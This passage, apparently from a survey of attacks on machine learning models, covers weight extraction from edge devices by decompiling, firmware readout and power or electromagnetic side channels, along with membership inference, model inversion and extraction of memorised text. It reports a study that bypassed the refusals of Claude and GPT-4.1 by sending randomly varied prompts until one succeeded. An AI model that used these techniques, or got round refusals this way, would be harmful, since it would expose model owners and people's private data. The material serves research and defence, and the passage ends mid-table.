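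The attacker then runs the program and monitors its memory to see which functions pass data to each other and where the weights are. Every input goes through the whole network, so any input of the right format works. The attacker doesn't need the millions of carefully chosen queries that exact extraction through an API requires.

Li and colleagues recovered nearly identical models from 88 unquantized programs built from 12 common networks. After they corrected some errors, all the recovered models gave accurate results. Quantized programs were harder because the tool has to convert the integers back into ordinary weights and learns part of this conversion from data. The copies recovered from eight such programs had an average accuracy of 72%.

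An earlier decompiler, BTD, also recovered nearly identical models from programs for the x86 processors common in desktop computers. In *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, Liu, Yuan and Wang (2022) recompiled the recovered models into programs that behaved like the originals. Li and colleagues later found that 57.9% of BTD's training data for the TVM compiler also appeared in its test data. When they removed the overlap, BTD often misidentified layers, especially in programs from other versions of TVM.

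### Reading the memory of a microcontroller

A microcontroller stores its program and the network's weights together in flash memory as one block of data, called firmware. There is usually no app package or file system to search. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists typical chips with 1 or 2 megabytes of flash, which is small enough that an attacker who can read the memory can copy all of it.

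Attackers usually get in through a debug port, a set of pins that engineers use to load programs and inspect memory during development. If the manufacturer leaves the port open, anyone with the device and suitable equipment may be able to read out the firmware. Many chips have a setting called readout protection that blocks this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list it, along with secure boot and write protection, as light enough for such small chips. Secure boot makes the chip reject firmware that the manufacturer has not approved, and write protection prevents changes to the memory, so neither keeps the weights secret.

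Huckelberry and colleagues describe exposed interfaces as easy to exploit but easy to close with the safeguards built into the chip. They give memory extraction a CVSS severity score of 4.6 out of 10, slightly higher than the 4.2 they give side-channel attacks, which are more complex. Both scores are for an attacker with physical access, and neither measures how many products leave the port open. Only 9 of about 347 publications on machine learning for microcontrollers between 2015 and 2023 dealt with security.

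Even if the port is closed, an attacker may be able to get the firmware elsewhere. Manufacturers may send new models to devices over a network, and the smallest devices often lack the resources for standard encrypted connections. An attacker who intercepts an unencrypted update gets the weights without opening the device.

### Language models on phones and in browsers

Some language models are now small enough to run on phones. Huang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which are meant for mobile devices. Others run in a web browser, which must first download the weights. Browsers isolate downloaded code to protect the rest of the computer, but this does not hide the model from the computer's owner.

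Encrypting a language model's file, like encrypting a small classifier's, still leaves the decrypted weights in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor, could keep the weights hidden, but it has too little memory and computing power for a whole language model. Researchers have therefore proposed disguising the weights so that the ordinary GPU can do the heavy calculations with them, and using the TEE to correct the results.

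Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke several of these schemes in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Two common ways to disguise a weight matrix are to shuffle its columns and to multiply each column by a secret number. But multiplying a column keeps its weights in the same proportion. For example, doubling a column that contains the weights 3 and 4 gives 6 and 8.

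Many companies start from a public model and adjust it with their own data. The columns of the adjusted model's weights remain similar to the public ones, so an attacker can match the two sets and undo the shuffling of the columns. Some schemes also add extra numbers to the weights, but the attacker can remove most of these by comparing several disguised versions. Finally, the attacker trains the resulting model on a small number of answers from the device.

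The copies performed about as well as the originals. Zhou and colleagues tested public models with up to 1.5 billion parameters as stand-ins for proprietary ones, so their results show that the published schemes are weak, but not that anyone has stolen a commercial phone's language model this way.

Many on-device language models have public weights, so someone who extracts an unmodified copy from a phone gains nothing they couldn't have downloaded. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models. If a company has adjusted a public model, only its changes to the weights are secret.

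## How can weights be recovered from power use and electromagnetic emissions?

A manufacturer can encrypt the model file, close the debug port and decrypt the weights only inside a chip that outsiders cannot read. But the chip still has to multiply inputs by those weights, and its circuits use slightly different amounts of power depending on the numbers they process. An attacker who measures these differences can infer the weights without reading any memory.

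### Why computation leaks information

A chip represents a number as a row of bits, and each bit is a high or low voltage on a wire. Switching a wire between the two moves electric charge, which takes energy. The moving charge also creates a magnetic field that a small coil near the chip can pick up. The signal from one switch is too faint to notice, but when a 32-bit number changes, up to 32 bits can switch at once.

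Attackers use a leakage model, a rule that predicts the strength of the signal from the value the chip is handling. The simplest rule is that the signal grows with the number of 1 bits, called the Hamming weight. For example, this rule predicts a stronger signal for 15 (1111 in binary, with a Hamming weight of 4) than for 16 (10000 in binary, with a Hamming weight of 1).

A second model uses the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. When 8 (1000) replaces 7 (0111), all four bits flip, although 8 contains only one 1. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Hamming weight usually suits a number travelling along the wires between components, while the Hamming distance suits a number that overwrites another in a register, one of the processor's small internal stores.

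Neither model is exact, and the rest of the chip adds noise. Attackers therefore make many recordings, called traces, each covering one inference or part of one. Averaging traces of the same inference reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of traces, so averaging 50 cuts it to about a seventh.

### Testing a guess against the measurements

The standard method is correlation power analysis. (With electromagnetic recordings, it is called correlation electromagnetic analysis, but the calculation is the same.) It recovers one weight at a time:

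1. **Measure.** The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace for each.
2. **Guess and predict.** The attacker picks a possible value for the weight, multiplies it by each input, and uses the leakage model to predict the signal.
3. **Compare.** The attacker calculates how closely the predictions match the measurements at the moment of the multiplication.
4. **Repeat.** After trying every possible value, the attacker keeps the one that fits best.

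The usual measure of fit is the Pearson correlation between the predictions *p* and the measurements *m*, where p̄ and m̄ are their averages:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The correlation coefficient is 1 when the predicted and measured values rise and fall in exact proportion, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power each bit uses, because the units don't affect the coefficient.

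Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker supplies the inputs 3, 5, 7 and 11. The table gives each product, its binary form and its number of 1 bits.

| Input | True weight 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001 (2) | 15 = 1111 (4) | 18 = 10010 (2) |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 (4) | 25 = 11001 (3) | 30 = 11110 (4) |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 (3) | 35 = 100011 (3) | 42 = 101010 (3) |
| 11 | 33 = 100001 (2) | 55 = 110111 (5) | 66 = 1000010 (2) |

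Without noise, the measured signal follows the pattern 2, 4, 3, 2. A guess of 3 predicts exactly this pattern, so its correlation is 1. A guess of 5 predicts 4, 3, 3, 5, which gives r = −2.25 / 2.75, or about −0.82, so the attacker can reject it.

The guess 6 also has a correlation of 1. Doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end, so 3, 6, 12 and 24 all produce the same number of 1 bits for every input. More inputs would not distinguish these guesses, so the attacker has to measure another step of the calculation.

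The chip usually adds each product to a running total next. Suppose the total is 1 before each addition. If the weight is 3, the new totals are 10, 16, 22 and 34, which have 2, 1, 3 and 2 one-bits. If the weight is 6, they are 19, 31, 43 and 67, which have 3, 5, 4 and 3 one-bits. An attacker who measures the addition can therefore tell which guess is right.

Attackers often target the running total from the start. After the chip has processed input number *j*, the total is

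s(j) = s(j − 1) + w(j) × x(j)

An attacker who has recovered the earlier weights can calculate s(j − 1) and knows the input x(j), so only w(j) is unknown. Nine 8-bit weights have about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible combinations, but recovering them one at a time takes only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer, and recover that layer's weights the same way.

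An attacker who already knows the weights can use the same calculation to recover a user's input. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) applies side-channel attacks to the prompts and replies of language models.

### Finding the architecture first

To predict a running total, the attacker has to know which multiplications the network performs and in what order. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published attacks and finds that every method for recovering weights either assumes a known architecture or extracts it first.

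A trace of power use or electromagnetic emissions can show much of a network's architecture. Different types of layer access memory differently, which leaves different patterns in the trace. On a simple processor, an attacker can count the layers by eye and estimate the number of neurons in each from how long that layer takes to run. The function applied to each neuron's total also affects the trace. ReLU and softmax take noticeably different times, while sigmoid and tanh take similar times but use power differently.

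Most of these methods assume that the network follows common designs, such as square kernels (the small grids of weights that an image network slides across the picture). Horváth, Lauret and colleagues recorded traces of a 2-by-2 kernel and a 1-by-4 kernel on an FPGA. The traces looked much alike, but a slight difference in timing distinguished them. An attacker who considered only square kernels could have mistaken the 1-by-4 kernel for the 2-by-2 one.

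In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) aimed to recover architectures that no one had seen before. They targeted Google's Edge TPU, a neural network accelerator, on a Coral development board. They removed the fan and heat sink and scanned the chip's surface in a 10-by-10 grid to find where it leaked most. They also worked out the chip's undisclosed clock speed, 500 MHz, from its emissions.

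Earlier attacks often trained a classifier on recordings of known architectures, and the classifier then failed on unfamiliar ones. Kurian and colleagues instead ran candidate layers on the device during the attack, compared their emissions with the target's, and identified the target's layers one at a time. They recovered each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91% accuracy. They tested the method on large image networks, including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50.

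TPUXtract recovers the architecture but none of the weights. It also assumes that the attacker can load other models onto the device and set the target's weights and biases to zero. That is plausible on a development board, but a locked consumer product may not allow it.

### Experiments on microcontrollers

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues showed that electromagnetic measurements can reveal both the architecture and the weights of a small network. They used two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They first learned to recognise the activation functions by recording ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softmax for random inputs between −2 and 2, according to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021).

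They then recovered the weights by correlation analysis, trying values in steps of 0.01. The 8-bit chip handles a 32-bit number one byte at a time, so they could check each byte of a product separately. The correlations also revealed where one layer ended and the next began.

Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) report in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* that their copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits had an average weight error of 0.0025, and its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.01%. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the accuracy difference was 0.36%. But the attack did not recover the biases, and Kurian and colleagues list the attempt to recover weights from the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

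Joud and colleagues aimed to recover weights more precisely, and from a more powerful chip, a Cortex-M7 running at 25 MHz. They left the chip's packaging closed and held an electromagnetic probe near it. They assumed the attacker knew the network's architecture, so their attack recovers only weights.

Their network stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, 8 bits give the exponent (the rough size) and 23 bits give the remaining digits. Testing all 2³² possibilities would be slow, so they first tested combinations of the exponent and the first 8 of these digits, and kept the best few. They then searched ever smaller intervals around these candidates. From a single multiplication, they recovered the weight 0.793281 to within 0.00000005, using 150,000 traces averaged down to 3,000.

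They then recovered all 64 weights of a five-layer network. The largest error was less than 0.000007, and 61 of the weights were within 0.0000001 of their true values. However, they had built this network for the experiment. It had no biases, all its weights were positive, and it had not been trained.

Their other tests show why they simplified it:

- **Signs.** After a ReLU, every input to the next layer is zero or positive. The weights 3 and −3 then give products that differ only in sign, and correlation on the product can't distinguish them. Joud and colleagues checked instead whether each new product made the running total larger or smaller. In low-noise simulations, this gave the correct sign for 91.6% of weights, but only 78.8% of neurons had every sign right.
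- **Biases.** The chip adds the bias to a total that may be much larger, and rounding then removes most of the bias's digits. In another simulation, they recovered 96.8% of weights to within 0.001, but only 35.8% of biases. These figures leave out the cases with the wrong sign.
- **Timing.** The attacker has to find the right moment in the trace for each weight. On the Cortex-M7, the operations were hard to see, so the researchers assumed that the attacker could study an identical device first.

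The researchers also wrote their own program for the network and turned off the compiler's optimisations, so the chip stored the result of every multiplication in memory. Ordinary software may store fewer of these results, which would give an attacker fewer chances to recover the weights.

An identical device can help the attacker even more. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used a template attack, which learns what the signal looks like from a practice device instead of relying on a simple count of bits. They recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on a Cortex-M4 and used them to build a statistical description of the signal for each class of products. They then attacked an unknown 32-bit weight, 1.43, and recovered every bit in 99% of attempts with 171 new traces and in all attempts with 263 or more.

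But this was one weight, the first in a tiny network, and they built the templates on the same physical board they attacked. An attacker would normally build the templates on one unit and attack another, and small differences between the units could make the templates less accurate.

### Experiments on graphics processors

GPUs are harder targets because they perform many multiplications at once and do not always schedule them in the same order. *BarraCUDA* was the first successful attack on the weights of a network running on a GPU. The researchers attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers for cameras, robots and similar devices. They assumed a known architecture and recovered weights and, on the Jetson Nano, biases.

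The researchers removed the heat sinks and placed a probe between capacitors in the power supply. Nvidia does not publish the code that performs the calculations, so they examined the compiled program to find the order of the sums. They also practised on the same hardware to learn when each weight leaked, comparing traces in which the weight stayed fixed with traces in which it varied and looking for moments when the two groups differed.

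On the Jetson Nano, the researchers attacked the first two layers of a version of the image classifier EfficientNet-B0 with 16-bit floating-point weights. They considered only values between −5 and 5, which left about 35,000 candidates per weight. Some parameters needed as many as 20 million traces. Recording took 10 days, aligning the recordings took one or two more, and the analysis took about six minutes per weight. Their summary lists 9,564 extracted parameters.

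On the Orin Nano, the weights were 8-bit integers with 256 possible values, and 300,000 traces were enough on average. The researchers extracted 316 parameters from the first layer but could not continue to the second, because the GPU has an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the results in one step. The running total in the second layer therefore changes by four unknown products at a time, leaving about 4.3 billion combinations to test.

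An attacker can get around this by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero. This is easy in the first layer but much harder in later ones, whose inputs are the outputs of earlier layers. The researchers suggested ways to do it but did not show that they work in deep layers.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that newer Nvidia GPUs use for large multiplications. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group use the same weight at the same time. *Kraken* added up the predicted signals of all threads that shared a weight, which matched the measured signal better than *BarraCUDA*'s prediction for a single thread.

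Because a kernel applies the same weight to many parts of an image, the researchers could also combine measurements from three of the times a weight was applied. This let them identify one weight with little more than 10,000 traces. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on an Orin Nano, for which they report averages of 100,000 to 300,000 traces. This attack also recovers only weights, and the attacker must be able to choose the inputs.

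Researchers also ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a desktop GPU and placed an antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to recover the eighth, in each of three matrices. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one matrix, but only near the top in the other two. The experiment shows that weights can affect a signal a metre away. It falls far short of copying a language model, and the researchers say the attack is not yet practical.

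They point out, however, that an attacker may not need to recover every weight. If a company has adapted a public language model with LoRA, a method that changes only a small subset of the weights, the attacker can download the rest.

| Experiment | Hardware | Architecture | Weights | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI Neural Network* | Microcontrollers | Recovered | Recovered | Small networks, without biases |
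| Joud and colleagues | Cortex-M7 microcontroller | Assumed known | Recovered | 64 positive weights |
| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Assumed known | Recovered | 1 weight, exact to the last bit |
| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Recovered | Not recovered | Architectures of large image networks |
| *BarraCUDA* | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Assumed known | Recovered | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
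| *BarraCUDA* | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Assumed known | Recovered | 316 parameters in one layer |
| *Kraken* | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Assumed known | Recovered | 288 weights in one layer |

The largest count stated in these experiments is still *BarraCUDA*'s 9,564 parameters. That is less than 1% of EfficientNet-B0, which has millions.

### Why complete models are still out of reach

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues identify several obstacles to copying a whole model this way. Attacks depend heavily on the platform, because a microcontroller, an FPGA and a GPU perform the same network's sums in different orders and leak in different ways. An attacker therefore has to repeat much of the preparation for each. Parallel hardware also adds noise and makes individual layers harder to recognise.

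The attacker also has to know the exact inputs. This is easy on a development board, but the owner of a smart camera can choose what it films and still not know the pixel values that reach the network.

Errors can also accumulate from layer to layer. A wrong weight makes the calculated inputs to the next layer wrong, which can cause errors in the weights recovered from them. The reviewers simulated this by adding random errors to trained image classifiers. MobileNet stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if the correlation between the copied and original weights was at least 0.9994. The best correlation they report for existing attacks is 0.9975. The damage depends on the architecture, since DenseNet-121 needed a correlation of only 0.997 to stay above 80% accuracy.

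In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found that small errors often disappear. They changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and followed the running total. More than 80% of the time, rounding made it identical to the original total within a few additions. ReLU also removes errors, because it turns every negative number into zero, including slightly wrong ones. These findings are compatible with the reviewers' result, since the reviewers disturbed all the weights at random and Qaiss and colleagues changed only one very slightly. Together, the results suggest that an attacker can tolerate errors in the last digits but not much larger ones.

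Qaiss and colleagues found a more serious problem in deep networks. They simulated an attacker who sees the Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step without noise. They counted the traces this attacker needs to make a copy as accurate as the original, and compared that number with the traces needed to recover an AES key.

| Target | Layers | Size | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
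| AES | First round only | 16 bytes of key | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces the attack needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights seemed to matter little. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but the attack succeeded on only one of them. For ResNet-18, the computing alone cost more than $5,000.

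One reason weights in deeper layers are hard to recover is that networks discard information. A cipher scrambles its data so that every step looks random, which gives the attacker a different number to test each time. An image classifier reduces thousands of pixels to one label, and many values in its deeper layers are zero or nearly the same for every picture. An attacker can't test a guess about a weight if the number it multiplies hardly changes. Photographs similar to the training data worked much better than random inputs because they produced more variety in deep layers. For the larger networks, choosing the part of the image where each weight was multiplied by the widest range of values also helped.

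Rounding is the other cause. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced about 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16. If the running total is 8, adding 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two weights that give these products look identical to the attacker. This happens more often as the total grows. Even 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to recover every weight of the small network exactly, although 5,000 gave a copy that worked as well as the original.

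These findings weaken the prediction in *BarraCUDA* that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first ones. The paper describes a complete extraction as beyond its researchers' resources but possible for a rich company or a state. Such an attacker might have enough computing power, since at six minutes per weight, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine but about six weeks on a hundred. However, the researchers attacked only randomly chosen weights in two layers, and the simulations show that the difficulty grows with depth.

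Real measurements also contain noise. With a little simulated noise, recovering the small network took about 200,000 traces. When Qaiss and colleagues doubled the noise, it took 400,000, and when they doubled it again, 800,000 were not enough. At a noise level based on *BarraCUDA*'s measurements, recovering even the first layer of a network took more than 10 million.

Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device. They copied VGG-11, which is far larger than anything in the hardware experiments, but they used simulated traces without noise. Better leakage models could reduce the number of traces needed, as *Kraken* did on Tensor Cores. A partial copy can be useful too. When the researchers kept the recovered layers and trained the rest from scratch, they needed much less training data to match the original's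 accuracy.

### How this differs from extraction through an API

Extraction through an API relies on a network's answers, but a side-channel attacker can ignore them. Joud and colleagues' attacker needs only the inputs and the emissions, so hiding the confidence scores would not stop the attack. The attacker can also measure the calculation inside each neuron and so separate its incoming weights from its outgoing ones, which isn't possible with queries. This works only if the attacker can resolve ambiguities between values such as 3 and 6.

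Quantization makes exact extraction through an API harder, because that requires very precise outputs, but it helps a side-channel attacker by leaving fewer possible values to test for each weight. The attacker loses this advantage when the hardware adds several products in one step.

An API attacker pays mainly for queries. A side-channel attacker can reuse one set of traces for many weights but has to analyse each weight separately, so the computing grows with the size of the model. The number of traces needed depends on the noise, the depth of the network, and whether the manufacturer has added protections such as masking (mixing random numbers into the calculation) or shuffling the order of its steps. The attacker also needs a probe, an oscilloscope, an identical device to practise on and considerable expertise.

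Some researchers combine physical measurements with queries to the model. Qaiss and colleagues describe work by Coqueret and others that uses electromagnetic measurements to tell whether a particular ReLU neuron is on or off. This gives the attacker some of the information that they would have to infer from bends in the output if they only had API access.

A side-channel attack on a purchased device needs no account and leaves no server log. *BarraCUDA* recorded up to 20 million traces in 10 days. Running that many inferences through an API capped at 1,000 queries a day would take about 55 years.

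## What can an attacker learn about people's data?

Some attackers want personal data more than they want the model. It may belong to people whose records the developer used for training, such as patients whose scans were used to train a network to detect tumours, or to people who use the finished model.

### Finding out whose records the developer used

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record, so the attack reveals only one new fact, but that fact can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training set learns that the person has HIV.

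The simplest attack uses the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about an example. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.70 gives 0.36. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so their loss is often lower than that of new examples. The attacker chooses a threshold, such as 0.1, and treats every example with a lower loss as part of the training data.

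This can mislead the attacker, because some examples are easy for any model. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.01 on a clear photograph of a dog and 0.22 on a blurred photograph of a cat. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would guess that only the dog photograph was in the training data. But models trained on neither photograph might have a loss of 0.01 on the dog and 1.20 on the cat. That suggests the model was trained on the cat photograph, since its loss is much lower than expected, but the dog's low loss is no evidence of membership.

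Attackers can estimate these typical losses with shadow models, which *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) describes. The attacker trains several models on data that resembles the private data. They know which examples each shadow model was trained on, so they can learn how the outputs differ between members and non-members. LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, uses 32 to 256 such models. Some are trained on the record being tested and some are not, and the attacker checks which group the target model's loss on the record fits better.

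False alarms are a serious problem when most candidates are not members. The share of accusations that are correct, called precision, is

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where *p* is now the share of candidates who are members, TPR is the share of members the attack detects, and FPR is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. One loss-threshold attack on an image classifier had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 14.27%. If half the candidates are members, its precision is 87%. But suppose an attacker with the same error rates tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are members. The attack flags 99 members and about 128 non-members, so its precision is only 44%.

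*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined 13 attacks that need only a classifier's outputs to infer whether a record was in its training data. When 10% of candidate records were assumed to be in the training data, only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset reached a precision of at least 95%. None of the 13 attacks was both effective and computationally practical against an accurate model that did not overfit, meaning one that did about as well on new data as on its training data.

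Some researchers conclude that membership inference is a weak privacy threat under realistic conditions. That seems right for most people in a large training set, but less so for people whose records are unusual. In one test, the LiRA attack identified 2.2% of the members while wrongly flagging only 1 in 100,000 non-members. A hospital or small company with little data may also release a model that overfits, which makes membership easier to infer.

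Language models are harder targets. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested LiRA on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out that many APIs withhold the scores that such attacks use, so customers of commercial services often have less information than these researchers did.

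### Reconstructing a face

Model inversion tries to recreate training data that the attacker does not have. The usual target is a face-recognition model that gives each known person a label. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, describe the common method:

1. **Get a generator.** The attacker trains a network on public photographs to turn a list of numbers, *w*, into a realistic face, G(*w*).
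2. **Ask the target.** The attacker gives the face to the target model and reads the probability it assigns to the victim's label, *y*.
3. **Improve the face.** The attacker adjusts *w* to raise that probability while keeping the face realistic, and repeats.

In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the *w* that minimises

−ln P(*y* | G(*w*)) + λ × L(*w*)

where L(*w*) is a penalty for unrealistic faces and λ sets its importance. If an API returns probabilities, the attacker can search by trial and error. An attacker with the weights can calculate directly which adjustments help.

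Researchers have reported success rates above 90%, but they usually measured success by checking whether a second model, trained on the same private photographs, classified the attack's image as the victim. Ho and colleagues re-examined 27 combinations of attacks, models and data, and found that many of the faces counted as successes did not look like the victim. In one test, the second model accepted 89% of the faces that did not resemble the victim, but fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people. The attack had produced images that both models misclassified in the same way, much like adversarial examples.

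*DiffMI* (2025) defends testing reconstructed faces on recognition models that the attacker did not use to make them, because an attacker may want to impersonate the victim on another system. A reconstructed face that unlocks the victim's account is harmful even if no person would recognise the victim in it, but it does not show that the attacker has learned what the victim looks like.

### Extracting memorised text

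Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this on four commercial models in 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent random variations of the instruction, with shuffled words or altered letters, until one worked. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

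| Model | Share of the book extracted almost word for word |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These are the best results for one very famous book. Most of the experiments on 11 copyrighted books produced no more than 10% of the text. The experiments also used books that an open model was already known to have memorised. A private letter that appeared once in the training data would probably be much harder to extract, and the attacker might not know how it begins. Still, the experiments show that refusals and output filters do not reliably keep memorised text secret.

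### Does it help to have the weights?

Someone who runs a language model on their own machine can avoid the provider's filters and calculate the probability of any text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares two ways of finding memorised passages of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B, an open model. When the model always output the most likely next token, it reproduced 7.24% of the passages exactly. Under the second method, which calculates the probability of each passage, 20.91% counted as extractable.

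An attacker needs the passage in advance to do this calculation, so it does not reveal an unknown text by itself, but it does let the attacker test guesses. Sablayrolles and colleagues cite an experiment that searched for a US social security number (SSN) by comparing the probabilities of "My SSN is X" for different values of X.

For membership inference, Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in 2019 that the weights add nothing. They assumed that training ends at a particular set of weights, θ, with a probability proportional to

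exp(−L(θ) / T)

Here L(θ) is the total loss on the training examples, and T measures how random the training is. They proved that the best possible attack then depends on the score

(τ − ℓ) / T

where ℓ is the model's loss on the record and τ is roughly the typical loss of models that have not seen it. In the earlier example, the cat has τ = 1.20 and ℓ = 0.22. If T is 1, the score is 0.98. An attacker who started with a 50% belief that the cat was a member should raise it to 73%. The dog's score is 0, so the belief stays at 50%.

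The weights affect this score only through the loss, so an attacker who can get the loss from an API gains nothing from also having the weights. But an API that returns only labels does not reveal the loss, while someone with the device can often read the model's full output scores. A device can therefore give the attacker more information than an API, even if the theorem holds.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, challenged the theorem's assumption. Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in steps based on small batches of examples. Suri and colleagues showed that, under their own assumptions about SGD, the probability of reaching particular weights depends on more than the loss. The best attack also has to consider how the record would have moved the weights, which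 is given by

H⁻¹∇ℓ

The gradient, ∇ℓ, describes how the record's loss changes when each weight changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the loss curves around the final weights. An attacker needs the weights to calculate either.

On a small network that sorts shopping records into 100 categories, an attack based on this result found 7.52% of members when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. LiRA found 0.98% at the same error rate. The attack was only slightly better than LiRA on pictures of clothes, and slightly worse on handwritten digits.

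The attack also assumes that the attacker knows every other record in the training set. To check whether this knowledge explained the advantage, the researchers gave it to an attack that uses only outputs. On a smaller version of the shopping data, the output-only attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for theirs. The weights therefore seem to help even when both attacks have this knowledge. But without knowledge of the other records, the new attack performed much worse, and its calculations require too much computation for most large networks. Suri and colleagues present it as a tool for auditors, who may have the training data, rather than for attackers.

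Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, developed an attack for someone who has the weights but does not know how the developer trained the model. Theory suggests that the final weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example:

θ ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

The attacker calculates a gradient for every candidate and searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the weights. Candidates with large coefficients were probably in the training data.

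The attacks targeted ResNet-18 networks trained on three collections of small photographs. The table gives the share of members each attack found while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 non-members.

| Photographs | Does the attacker know how the developer trained the model? | LiRA, using outputs | *ImpMIA*, using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 7.90% | 14.86% |
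| CINIC-10 | No | 2.27% | 5.32% |
| CINIC-10 | Yes | 7.59% | 3.67% |

In the "No" rows, the attacker also did not know what share of the candidates were members, and many non-members came from other collections. With full knowledge, LiRA did better than *ImpMIA* on CINIC-10 without using the weights. The weights helped most when the attacker could not build good shadow models, which is likely to be true of someone who has copied a model from a phone. However, *ImpMIA* works best when the candidates include most or all of the training set, and such an attacker is unlikely to have that collection.

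### Observing someone else's inputs

An API attacker normally sees only their own inputs and the network's outputs. Someone near a device may be able to use a side-channel attack to observe another person's inputs while the network processes them, so the attack can expose users whose data was never used for training.

An attacker who already knows the weights can use correlation analysis to recover an input. But the user may submit a photograph only once, in which case the attacker cannot average many traces of it. Most experiments have therefore used very simple pictures or tried to learn only one fact about the input.

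*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attacks, including one from 2018 in which Lingxiao Wei and others recovered images of handwritten digits from the power use of an FPGA accelerator. Multiplications with bright pixels used more power than those with the dark background, so the attacker could draw the digit's silhouette by marking each measurement as high or low. The attacker had to measure the power use and know how the accelerator handled the image. The method suits black-and-white digits, but would lose much of the detail in a colour photograph.

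Liu, van Hoek and colleagues tried to recover only the category of a picture. An attacker who learns that a patient's scan shows a particular disease does not need the scan itself. They held an electromagnetic probe near a capacitor on an FPGA board and on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small cheap computer. They recorded one trace per picture for at least 10,000 pictures, used 90% of the traces to develop a classifier, and tested it on the rest. There were ten categories, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

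| Device | Network | Pictures | Network's own accuracy | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
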